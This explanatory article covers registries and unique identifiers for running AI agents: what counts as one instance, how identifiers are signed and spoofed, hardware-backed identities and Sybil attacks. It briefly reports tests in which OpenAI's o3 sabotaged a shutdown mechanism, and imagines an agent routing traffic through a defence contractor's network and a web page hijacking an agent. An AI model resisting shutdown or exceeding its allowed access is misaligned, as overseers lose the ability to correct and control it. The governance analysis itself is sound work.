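# Registries and unique identifiers for running AI agents

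## Running agents, identifiers and reasons to count copies

An agent registry is a record of the AI agents that are running, with a separate entry for each one. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, such as booking a flight, repairing a program or handling a bank's loan applications. Since 2023, researchers have proposed giving every running agent its own identifier. Some would add a registry so that a developer or regulator could find out which agents are acting, for whom, and perhaps how many copies of one model are running. Whether that count should be trusted, and for what purpose, depends on distinctions that people don't usually make when they talk about "an AI".

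### One model, many instances

A model is a trained set of parameters, the numbers that determine how the software turns an input into an output. Its developer trains it once and can then run the same parameters any number of times. *Train once, deploy many*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model but only a few dozen to run a copy of it.

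A "copy" here means a set of parameters in the memory of some chips, and it can serve hundreds of people at once. The chips must read the parameters from memory for each new piece of text they produce. This takes time, so the operator uses each reading for a whole batch of conversations, while keeping each conversation's stored context separate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an idealised calculation for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Extra users make the rack more productive up to about 870 at once, if each sends about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) and receives 1,000. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how agents work, the figure drops to about 130.

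Counting chips or loaded copies does not give a count of agents. The relevant unit is the instance, which is one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history of interaction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to a process on a computer. A laptop can run the same program five times at once, and the operating system gives each run a process ID so that it can monitor or restrict that run alone. An instance need not have any hardware to itself, but it merits separate treatment because two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently, and an attacker can hijack one without affecting the others. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a conversation that a user resumes after a month.

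An instance (the parent) can also start other instances (its children). *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the makers of Kimi K2.5, who say that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. The number of copies can then rise without anyone deciding that it should.

The system is the level between the model and the instance. It is the product that a company builds around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, has run on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a "harness" that runs the loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and a "scaffold" that supplies tools and memory. Two agents can share a model and still differ a good deal in what they can do.

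Each instance involves several parties. The deployer runs the agents, for itself or for users, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, illustrates the roles with a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trained the model, so it is the developer. It also serves the model, so it shares the role of deployer with the company that writes the app and its instructions. The customer who asks for a meeting is the user and, in the terms used here, the principal. Even here, no single party sees everything. OpenAI may know that requests come from the app without knowing which customer is behind them. When people run agents on their own hardware, there may be no intermediary company.

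### Identifier, credential and registry entry

Aircraft offer a useful comparison. A tail number distinguishes one Boeing 747 from every other. Anyone could paint the same number on another plane, so the aircraft also carries a certificate showing its right to the number. An inspector can look up the owner in the aviation authority's register.

An agent's identifier, like an aircraft's tail number, is a string that refers to one instance and no other. Its credential, like the aircraft's certificate, is cryptographic evidence that the agent is entitled to present that identifier. The registry entry holds the facts attached to the identifier, and the registrar is the body that admits entries. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which also uses the tail-number comparison, shows why an identifier alone proves little. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one and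 attribute it to a reputable deployer, or attach someone else's genuine ID to the attacker's own agent. A registry that accepted identifiers without credentials would count such impostors under the wrong name or miss them.

The comparison with aircraft is weak in one respect. Airliners are slow and expensive to build, so the number of tail numbers in use cannot change much in an afternoon, but starting another instance of an AI agent costs almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting one is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one.

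### What a count is for

If a bank limits each agent to ten payments an hour, a thousand copies can still send ten thousand payments an hour between them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that one agent moving data or money rapidly may do no harm, while vast numbers doing the same might cause server outages or a stock crash. To limit the total, a regulator needs a live count of the instances running at a given moment. The count should be broken down by principal, since a thousand copies with one owner are a different matter from a thousand copies with separate owners. Financial regulators already do something similar. The same paper notes that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size in order to combine data from their different accounts and brokers.

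Another reason to count copies is that agents built on the same model may have the same weaknesses. Shavit and colleagues show how a shared fault can defeat ordinary precautions. They imagine a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures. If a common fault takes down all the chatbots at once, the staff face the entire workload and lending stops. To judge how large such an event could be, a supervisor needs a total for each model. A rough total is enough, because the precautions for ten thousand copies differ far more from those for ten million than from those for twelve thousand. Repairing the fault also requires a list of who runs the copies. Counts and lists are needed most where many deployers run the same model, because a developer that serves every copy of its model can fix or withdraw them all without counting them. Even an exact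 count for one model could understate the danger, because hostile prompts that corrupt one model often work on others with similar training.

An investigator has a different need, which is to link an action to one copy of an agent and that copy to a person. Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to probe the router. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's access points. The records show that "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent, and the small agents no longer exist. The product name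 and build number identify only a kind of software, so the investigators still can't link the action to a copy or a person. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity. It requires traceability, and knowing exactly how many copies of Claude were running that day would not make it easier to establish.

Tracing an agent to its user does not always require a new ID system. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that starts sub-agents to make fraudulent phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, so the police can trace a call back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this with internet addresses instead, and that IDs would mainly save time in this example.

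A registry can be good enough for tracing agents but not for counting them. If a tenth of all running agents are registered, an investigator can trace an agent from that tenth, although fraudsters will presumably try to stay out of the registry. A count based on the same registry will be too low by an unknown factor unless someone can estimate its coverage, the share of all running agents that appear in it. An agent with three identifiers causes an investigator little trouble as long as all three lead to the same principal, but it is counted three times. Entries for agents that stopped last week help the police but inflate a count of running agents.

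### Existing figures count other things

Companies and researchers already publish or hold many numbers about AI use, but these may not substitute for a count of copies. *IDs for AI Systems* and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compare several existing records with instance identifiers, and none of those records uses the instance as its unit.

| Record | What it counts | Why the number differs from running agents |
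|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Customers of one service | One customer can run many instances at once |
| API keys and access tokens (codes that admit software to a service) | Permissions for a user or device at one service | Instances can share a key, and one agent may hold different keys at different services |
| IP addresses | Points of connection to the internet | Users share addresses, and addresses change |
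| Lists of products or models | Kinds of system | One entry stands for any number of copies |
| System cards (a developer's published description of a system) | Documents | A card covers what all copies have in common |

Published counts of users and models also don't show how many instances are running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's users at around one billion worldwide. Some of those people have no instance running at this moment and others have dozens, so the number of instances could be lower or higher than the number of users. Epoch AI separately projected that there would be about 30 notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by the start of 2027, but any one of them could be running as a million copies.

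Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from late 2025, is the closest thing to a published headcount. It starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens a day that GPT-5 was then processing. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

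The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, but a bigger problem is that the calculation measures the amount of work done, in human working days, rather than the number of agents. An agent that spends the day waiting for a reply to an email adds almost nothing to the total, while one that writes code without a pause may count as several workers. Each counts as one agent for a limit on combined payments or an estimate of how many copies share a fault.

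### From identification to counting

Researchers became interested in agent identifiers as a means of accountability, and counting agents has remained a minor concern. Shavit and colleagues suggested in 2023 that each agent instance could have a unique identifier, "similar to business registrations", with information about the user behind it. This was meant to deter harm, since people who expect a harmful agent to be traced back to them have a reason to be careful. They wanted identification to stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but banks and other parties to high-stakes dealings could insist on it. They also say that deployers and the owners of the chips may need to know roughly what agent jobs they are running so that somebody can shut agents down in an emergency, and that a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts might trigger an automatic halt. Each host would then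 have a rough count of the agents on its own machines, but nobody would have a total across all hosts.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, from January 2024, comes closest to proposing a count. In it, Chan and colleagues assess identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and suggest that "summary statistics based on agent identifiers" could inform governments and the public about how far agents operate in high-risk settings. They give no method for compiling the statistics. They also leave open whether an identifier should point to a particular agent or only signal that some agent is present. A statistician could tell a thousand agents from one agent that acts a thousand times only if identifiers pointed to particular agents. Sub-agents would also be hard to count because, according to the paper, no method exists for determining when an agent has created one. Later that year, *The Role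 of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* urged governments to support identifiers and other sources of information that outside researchers could analyse.

*IDs for AI Systems*, also from 2024, is the most detailed of the early designs and proposes only identification. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and they want services to keep admitting agents without IDs. This is a reasonable way to test an idea that carries privacy risks, but any count based on such a scheme would miss the agents without IDs.

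*Infrastructure for AI Agents* followed in January 2025 and covered three functions: attributing actions to agents and the people behind them, shaping how agents interact, and responding to harm. Under attribution, it lists binding an agent to a legal identity, certifying facts about the agent, and giving each instance an ID, but it does not list counting instances. Chan and colleagues mention a registry only in a list of research questions, where they ask whether there should be one for "certain agent IDs".

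More recent proposals do include a registry, also for tracing. In a workshop design published by AI Frontiers, a third party keeps a record linking each agent's pseudonymous identifier to a responsible legal person, much as a licence plate can be traced to a car's owner. Arbel and colleagues propose that groups of AIs act through a new kind of company with identifiable human owners. A register of these companies would count companies, regardless of how many copies worked inside each. Few rules yet require anyone to adopt either design. According to *AI Identity* (2026), as of April 2026 the United States had no federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard covered the full chain of delegation from a person to an agent and onward.

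## Deciding what counts as one agent

A registrar needs a rule for where one agent ends and the next begins before it can issue identifiers. Some robots might be easy to tell apart. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a robot's identity over time may be easier to certify if its internal hardware holds its long-term memory, does all of its thinking, does no thinking for other systems, and cannot be backed up. An agent that runs in a data centre meets none of these conditions.

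### A context window and an initial user

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, gives the most detailed rule so far. It defines an instance as an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text the model uses to produce its next output, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The user can be a person, a group or another piece of software, so an agent that starts a child instance can be the child's initial user. Because this short definition ignores stored memories, an appendix replaces the context window with the whole history of interaction.

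Chan and colleagues chose this unit for someone who is about to deal with an agent and wants to know what could affect its behaviour. Two instances of one model affect each other only if they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account, so the history of one is a poor guide to the behaviour of the other. Most of the decisions about specific cases follow from this reasoning.

| Event | Identifier | Reason |
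|---|---|---|
| A user opens a new chat | New | The chat has no earlier history |
| A user reloads a saved session | The old one | Earlier incidents and context still help to explain the agent's behaviour |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate one for each continuation, linked to their common ancestor | Neither continuation affects the other |
| Someone copies a conversation to start an instance for another user (a branch) | New, with a possible link to the original | The two share a past but can now behave differently |
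| Software combines two users' instances into a third (a merge) | New | Both users can carry on with their original instances |
| A framework builds a composite system out of several instances | New for the composite, while the parts keep theirs | The parts can go on running alongside it |
| A customer fine-tunes a system, training it further on their own data | A new system identifier, linked to the old one | The extra training can change behaviour |

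The last row depends on the identifier's format, which has one part for the system and another for the instance. Fine-tuning changes the system part, as does any change of the underlying model.

These rules work better for tracing agents than for counting them. Chan and colleagues tentatively let a reloaded session keep its identifier, but would also accept a new identifier linked to the old one. An investigator could trace the session either way, but a chat reopened 30 times could count as one entry or 31. Regenerated answers are also ambiguous. In one passage of the paper, regenerating an answer creates a new instance, which makes two in all. In another, each continuation gets its own identifier and both link to an ancestor, which could make three.

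Anyone counting agents should therefore settle on one rule for what counts as the same instance, and for reloaded sessions the better rule is to keep the old identifier. At least one working system, described in *Prime Agent* (2026), already does this. Its sessions are running while they carry out a task, idle while they wait in memory, and inactive once the software has unloaded them in a recoverable form. Each session keeps the same identifier throughout, as do the sessions of its sub-agents. By this rule, a conversation that a user resumes after a month is the same instance as before, although it was not running in the meantime. Regenerating an answer requires a similar distinction between branches that exist and branches that are running. A user who asks for five new versions of an answer and continues from the last has created six branches, including the original, and abandoned five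 of them.

Even a settled rule doesn't help if the deployer can't see the event it applies to. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user runs software at home that combines the outputs of two instances, and the deployer sees the two instances but not the composite. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new chat, which avoids the reload function and any link to the earlier identifier. Deployers could look for such cases by comparing the inputs of a user's different instances, but Chan and colleagues think this may be too invasive outside high-stakes settings.

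### Agents that outlast their models

A chat session is a natural unit for a chatbot, but less so for a personal agent that works for the same person for a year, over many sessions and several models. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue that such an agent consists of its stored identity, memory and "body" (its code, prompts, tools and policies), and that the model, host computer and chat account are replaceable. To test the idea, they built Enoch, a software body for agents, and moved an established agent to a different host, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and to a different chat service. The agent kept its identity, memory and the identifiers of its old tasks, though Zhao and Zhao don't claim that it behaved the same way afterwards.

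Under the rule in *IDs for AI Systems*, the switch from Codex to Claude would change the system part of the identifier. A registry that treated the whole string as the agent's name would record one agent stopping and another starting. If a developer replaced a popular model overnight, the registry might show millions of new agents even though nobody had started any. The simplest remedy is to keep the instance part of the identifier and update the model in the entry. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) similarly warns against permanently tying an agent's identity to a device, an internet address or a model instance, and separates the "logical agent" from whatever is running it.

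Identifiers that move with an agent create a different problem. If someone copies the agent's files to two servers, both copies hold the same identifier. Enoch stops the old copy before a move and then rejects any work that copy submits under its expired authority. This method relies on every copy following the rules, and Zhao and Zhao state that it does not protect against a malicious copy with its own working credentials. The sensible rule for a registry is that an agent keeps its identifier when it moves but needs a second one if it starts running in two places at once.

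### What philosophers count

Philosophers have arrived at similar units while asking what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates. The "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, fits better than the model itself or a piece of hardware. The model is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California.

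The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation history from the one before. The difference between instances and threads matters when a service switches from a fast model to a slower reasoning model halfway through a chat, which creates a second virtual instance but continues the same thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that software could in principle switch models at every token, so any thread would exist only at a very fine grain. That is a fair worry about minds, but a registrar can avoid it by treating the saved history as what persists.

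Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, but they take seriously two alternatives based on the character, or persona, that a model adopts. On the first, a conversation that turns a helpful assistant into a malicious one contains two individuals in succession. On the second, all conversations in which a model plays the same assistant share one individual. Ten thousand simultaneous chats could therefore contain one individual, ten thousand, or more than ten thousand, depending on the view.

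Much of this work is about which entities might have minds or deserve moral concern, and a registry can stay neutral on both. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes what a self is from how many times it is realised, so two systems may have the same self and still count as two. A registry needs to count the realisations. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels of analysis for counting these systems, and Beckmann and Butlin take them to mean that the right level can vary with the context. This seems correct for registries, but it doesn't settle which level suits which job.

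### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" identity, which links an agent's action to a person, and "thick" identity, which separates the agents themselves by their goals. A thickly identified agent could be a single instance, part of an instance, or a group of instances, as long as it is a stable unit pursuing a coherent set of aims.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because they doubt that holding humans liable will be enough. They give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. A court may sometimes have good reason to hold Wal-Mart liable as well, but the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to resemble the employee, because an agent's goals come from its training, instructions and memories, and a user who watched every decision would lose the benefit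 of having an agent. They therefore argue that the law should be able to penalise the agent directly, for instance by seizing assets it needs. This requires only that the agent change its plans in response to penalties, not that it be conscious.

Arbel and colleagues describe six obstacles to deciding what counts as one agent. First, agents can form swarms. When an agent starts 17 copies of itself, an observer can't easily tell whether they share one set of goals or each have their own. Second, the problem is harder when agents built on different models, even from rival companies, work together towards the same end. Third, an agent may change piece by piece, like the ship of Theseus, as it receives new parameters, instructions and memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Fourth, some instances exist only for a small task and others for years, so a general rule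 is hard to write. Fifth, someone can copy only the model's parameters, or the instructions too, or the entire conversation, and it may be unclear which resulting agent is the original. Sixth, researchers have to infer an agent's goals largely from its behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

The instance rule avoids several of these obstacles because it does not depend on agents' goals. Seventeen copies count as seventeen instances whatever their goals, and agents on different models are separate instances however closely they cooperate. A copy that inherits a conversation is a branch, so it gets a new identifier. Very short-lived agents strain the registry's equipment, but it is still clear how many there are. Gradual replacement needs a convention, such as keeping the identifier as long as the history continues. Observation is still a problem, but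 a milder one, because the deployer has to notice that an instance exists but does not need to know its goals.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties will fail if the law draws the boundary between agents in the wrong place. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences to keep Betty free, or give Betty her assets before a court can seize them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case, and as one agent in the second, punishing both twins.

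The example is convincing about units that are too small. If a group of instances shares a goal, shutting down only the one that broke the rules is an ineffective penalty, because another can take its place and the group loses very little. The example is less convincing about units that are too large. Suppose a court punished both twins for every offence, even when Betty didn't care about Anna. Betty would still have a reason to behave, since she would be punished too, but Anna would be punished for offences she didn't commit. Similarly, a regulator that shut down every instance of a model over one instance's offence would stop the offender, but it would also stop the work of everyone else who used the model, which would be unfair and expensive.

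The court in the story also needs to know what the twins care about. There is little evidence about what AI models care about. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from July 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the testers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. But telling models they would never run again may also have made survival more salient, whether or not they care about copies. Either way, a registrar couldn't use such results to decide how many agents are in a particular swarm.

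This matters little if penalties fall on people, because the registry can then enter the twins as one agent or two, as long as every entry leads to the person who answers for them. Arbel and colleagues' solution also doesn't require anyone to measure goals. They propose companies run by AIs, called "algorithmic corporations", and expect those AIs to share control only with others that have the same aims. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) replies that this would leave gaps and that the law must still consider the user's liability directly.

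### Twenty-five instances

Suppose a user asks an agent to cut a company's cloud-computing bill. The agent starts 17 copies of itself to examine different services, six agents on a cheaper second model to collect prices, and one on a third model to check the results. Including the original agent, 25 instances are now running on three models for one principal. If a different company serves each model, the companies see 18, six and one instances respectively, and none of them sees all 25.

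Counting agents by their goals could give any number from one to 25. The count is one if every instance is working only to reduce the bill, and three if instances share goals only with others on the same model. It is 25 if each instance pursues only its own subtask, so that a price collector would waste the checker's time to finish its list sooner. The count can also change during the task. If all the instances share a goal and a hostile web page then hijacks one of the price collectors, one agent becomes two, although no instance has started or stopped.

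A loose definition can lead a register to count the same software twice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" both for a copy that an agent makes of itself and for a system of several agents acting together. That breadth is useful in a paper about legal responsibility because it leaves few gaps. In a register, it would allow 26 entries for the cloud-computing job, one for each of the 25 instances and one for the group.

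### Matching the unit to the purpose

A limit on total authority should apply to the principal. As with the bank's limit on payments, a $100 cap on each of the 25 instances would let the group spend $2,500, and more if it started more children. A single allowance shared by all the principal's instances prevents this. An allowance for the original agent and its descendants would work less well, because the user could start a second original agent. A limit on the principal is also imperfect, since one person can act through several accounts or companies.

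Assigning liability requires two units, the instance and the principal. If one of the 18 instances on the first model cancels a service that a hospital depends on, investigators will want to know what instructions it had, whether someone had hijacked it, and who is responsible for it. The law determines how much the instance's own conduct matters. Blycha and colleagues describe it as an open question whether strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, should apply to the person responsible for the agent that directs a swarm. Under strict liability, a victim could recover damages without proving which copy acted, whereas the instance's behaviour could decide a negligence case. A goal-based unit becomes necessary only if the law starts to penalise AI agents themselves.

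The unit for recalling a faulty model is the model version. A defect in the second model affects six of the 25 instances, and the other 19 can keep running once someone has checked what they received from those six. The recall should also cover systems that customers have fine-tuned from the faulty version. These have their own system identifiers, so a search for the original identifier would miss them unless the entries were linked. If the fault lies in a corrupted document or conversation rather than in the model, the instances at risk are those that received the text, which could include agents on all three models.

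Instances are the best unit to register, even though two of these three jobs use a larger one. A registry's keeper can group instances by principal or model version, but cannot work out from a list of principals or models how many instances each has. Neither kind of registry would show how many agents there are if agents were counted by their goals.

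## Issuing identifiers and tying them to running software

Once a registrar has a rule for what counts as one instance, each instance needs an identifier that strangers can check. One of the six price collectors in the cloud-computing example might start up, request prices from a supplier's website and shut down ten minutes later. The supplier needs to know that the identifier it receives is genuine and belongs to the agent that sent it. Anyone counting agents also needs identifiers and instances to match one to one.

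### From start-up to shutdown

The deployer is the obvious party to create the identifier, because its servers start the instance. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can easily generate one whenever a user presses a "new chat" button, and it could do the same when a parent instance requests a child instance. In their two-part format, a colon separates the system identifier from the instance identifier. All six price collectors would share a system identifier, and each would have its own instance identifier. The deployer could add other details, such as the instance's exact start time.

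*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft standard last revised in October 2026, takes the opposite approach and puts no information in the identifier. Each identifier has 20 random consonants in four groups of five, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, which allows about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> possible strings. The draft excludes vowels and digits so that nobody registers identities in bulk in the hope of getting a word or a lucky number. Because the string doesn't describe the agent, it also stays correct when the agent moves to another model. The two-part format is more convenient for recalls, since anyone with a list of identifiers can pick out the instances of one system without looking anything up.

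The deployer then signs the ID, meaning the identifier and any facts attached to it. A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The deployer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with the text of the ID to produce a short code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key. The check fails if even one character of the ID has changed.

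The supplier still has to find out whose public key it is using. Secure websites handle this with certificates. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser receives a certificate from an independent organisation, called a certificate authority, confirming that a particular public key belongs to that web address. The browser checks that the authority is on its trusted list and that the site holds the matching private key. A deployer's certificate would work the same way and have the same limitation. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for their own web address, because the certificate covers only the address, not the business behind it.

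The price collector sends its ID with its request to the supplier. This is easy when the deployer deals directly with the service. If another company resells the deployer's system under its own name, the two companies have to cooperate for the ID to reach the end user. The supplier's software checks the signature, the certificate and the expiry date, then decides whether to answer.

If the price collector starts flooding the site with requests, the supplier can report the ID to the deployer, which can find that instance and shut it down. Chan and colleagues compare this with cancelling the agent's access code, which keeps it off only that one site. The deployer can also revoke the ID, either by publishing a list of cancelled IDs or by issuing short-lived credentials and refusing to renew them. Short-lived credentials save services from having to check a list, but a rogue agent can keep working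 until its current credential expires. Drake suggests a lifetime of five minutes as a starting point.

### Three ways to misuse an ID

For each of the three attacks that make a bare identifier untrustworthy, Chan and colleagues suggest a defence based on existing technology.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Alters an ID on its way to the service | An encrypted connection of the kind secure websites use, which exposes any change |
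| ID spoofing | Invents an ID and attributes it to a reputable deployer | The deployer's digital signature, with a trusted third party confirming who owns the key |
| Instance spoofing | Attaches someone else's genuine ID to a different agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and the particular output that the agent sends |

Instance spoofing is the hardest to prevent, because a copied ID still carries a valid signature. To link an ID to an agent's output, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to photographs and other content. Another defence is to give each instance its own private key and include the matching public key in its ID. The supplier then sends the agent a random number to sign, which an impostor who has copied only the ID can't do without the private key.

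An impostor who has also copied the private key will pass this test. The two agents then look like one, and an innocent user may be blamed for what the other agent does. Chan and colleagues worry that such users may lack the expertise to show where the ID system went wrong, so they don't want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. How often this kind of impersonation happens depends on where the key is stored and who vouches for it.

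### The deployer's own key

In the simplest arrangement, the deployer signs the IDs of all its instances with one key. A valid signature proves that the deployer vouched for the ID, but not how many agents the deployer is running. A deployer could sign 10,000 IDs without starting any agents, or give 10,000 agents the same ID, and every signature would be valid. A count based on these signatures is therefore only as reliable as the deployer's own records. Relying on those records may be acceptable if the deployer is a large company that allows audits.

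Self-hosted agents have no outside deployer to sign for them. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated getting website certificates. It could work with the software people use to run agents, so that services that require IDs would not shut out people who host their own. This would help with access but not much with counting, because without other checks, one person could collect as many IDs as they liked from an automated service.

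Identifiers could also be tied to domain names. AgentLair (2026), a blog on agent identity, describes a draft of such a scheme by employees of GoDaddy, Cisco and other organisations. Each certificate belongs to a particular version of an agent, and a log that nobody can rewrite records events in its lifecycle. But a version, like a model, can have any number of running copies.

### Thousands of copies under one name

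Existing login systems already have trouble telling copies of the same software apart. OAuth, the standard that lets one piece of software use another service on a person's behalf, gives each registered application a client ID. In *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients*, McGuinness imagines a company that uses a vendor's agent called planner-agent. A copy acting for an employee named Alice sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. Every check passes because Alice has approved the access and the token is valid. The log shows that planner-agent acted for Alice, but the vendor runs thousands of copies under that name, so nobody can tell which copy was responsible or whether another agent had started it. The vendor may have to disable planner-agent for all its customers.

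A registry based on client IDs would have one entry for all those copies. McGuinness objects to registering every copy as a separate application because 1,000 agents that each start five short-lived children a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. A database could handle that rate of one every 17 seconds, but administrators could not review each copy. They approve applications one at a time, on the assumption that there are few of them and that they seldom change. Rules written for planner-agent would also have to cover thousands of separate names.

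McGuinness instead keeps one registration for the application and adds the name of the copy to each token:

1. The application's owner publishes a list of the issuers it trusts to identify its copies.
2. When a copy starts, one of these issuers checks where it is running and signs a short-lived statement that names both the copy and the application.
3. The server that hands out tokens checks the statement against the owner's list, then issues a token that works only with that copy's private key.

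In the data theft, the log would now show that a copy called search-sub-92ae took the records and that planner-7f3c had started it. The vendor could stop renewing that copy's credentials and leave the others alone. But tokens already issued would normally work until they expired. An attacker who took over the issuer could also create names for copies that didn't exist.

The signed statement in this scheme is a workload credential. The word "workload" comes from cloud computing, and a charter on the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* page defines it as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose". A workload can be larger than the unit a registry needs. McGuinness counts a container or a process as an instance, excludes user sessions, and notes that one instance can serve many customers. A process that handles 50 people's conversations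 has one workload credential but contains 50 instances in the sense used here. If the operator restarts the process, the same conversations may continue under a new credential.

Counting workload credentials gives the number of processes. Counting instances would require each process to give every conversation its own identifier and sign that identifier. An outsider could then verify which process had issued each identifier, but would still have to trust the software in that process to issue one per conversation.

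### What a hardware chip proves

Drake's system goes further and ties identities to physical objects. The highest of its five tiers, "sovereign", uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign messages without releasing its private keys. The "portable" tier uses a physical smart card or security token. The three tiers below these use keys in a processor's secure enclave, virtual chips created by a cloud provider's software, and ordinary software keys.

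To enrol an agent in the sovereign tier, a registrar first checks a manufacturer's certificate confirming that a particular key belongs to one of its chips. The registrar then encrypts a random secret so that only this chip can recover it. Next, the registrar commands the chip to recreate its built-in key and create the agent's signing key. The chip uses the secret to authenticate its answers, which shows that both keys are in the same chip. Finally, the registrar derives a fingerprint from the built-in key and submits it to a central index, which rejects any chip that already backs another identity. The fingerprint stays reserved permanently, even if the agent retires.

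Enrolment therefore proves that a genuine chip from an accepted manufacturer holds the agent's signing key, and that this chip backs no other identity in the registry. Later signatures prove that whoever made them could use that chip, which Drake acknowledges could include malware on the same machine. The chip does not show which model is running, how it behaves or what its operator intends. As of late October 2026, Drake's own registrar was still using an earlier version of the procedure, and the new one had run only as a proof of concept on four chips.

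These guarantees don't make agents countable, even though nobody can copy a chip. Suppose a company runs 500 agents on a server with one TPM. Drake gives an identity to each "independently accountable actor" and not to "every execution instance", so all 500 could share one identity if the company answers for them together. The server's chip would normally support only one identity in the sovereign tier. If the company wanted 500, it would have to buy 499 security tokens or use the lower tiers, where an operator can often create as many keys as it wants. Agents in rented data centres would often be in the virtual tier, because a virtual machine usually gets a virtual chip.

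The number of chips isn't a reliable guide to the number of identities either. An agent with a backup chip has two chips but one identity. Somebody with ten security tokens can enrol ten identities and use them all for one agent, or for none. Drake accepts this mismatch, because the design is meant to deter abuse by making each new identity expensive and its holder answerable for how it behaves, which doesn't require the numbers of identities and devices to match.

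The register can also list agents as operational after they have stopped. Only the agent itself, using one of its keys, can declare that it has ceased operating, and a company might wipe its server before it does. Drake deliberately gives no registrar or governing body the power to revoke an identity, so nobody else can correct the entry. Services can refuse to deal with a dangerous agent, but a regulator that wanted to stop it would have to approach its operator.

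Although the hardware tier cannot be used to count running agents, it makes bulk registration expensive. If a security token cost $50, ten thousand portable identities would cost $500,000, whereas ten thousand software keys cost almost nothing.

### One operator behind many identities

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. An operator might do this to get around a limit on each agent's payments, or to give its own products thousands of good reviews. The attack would also inflate any count of agents.

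John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to prevent one computer from posing as several without a central authority. He considered computers that know each other only through messages sent over a network. Any of them can create keys and sign messages, and none can see who or what is at the other end. To decide whether two identities belong to different computers, each must either test them or rely on identities it has already accepted.

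One possible test is to make every identity solve a hard puzzle within a short time. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ρ participants, rounded down to a whole number, so 500 times the power allows 500 identities. This limit holds only if all identities are tested at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another with the same machine and create an unlimited number of identities.

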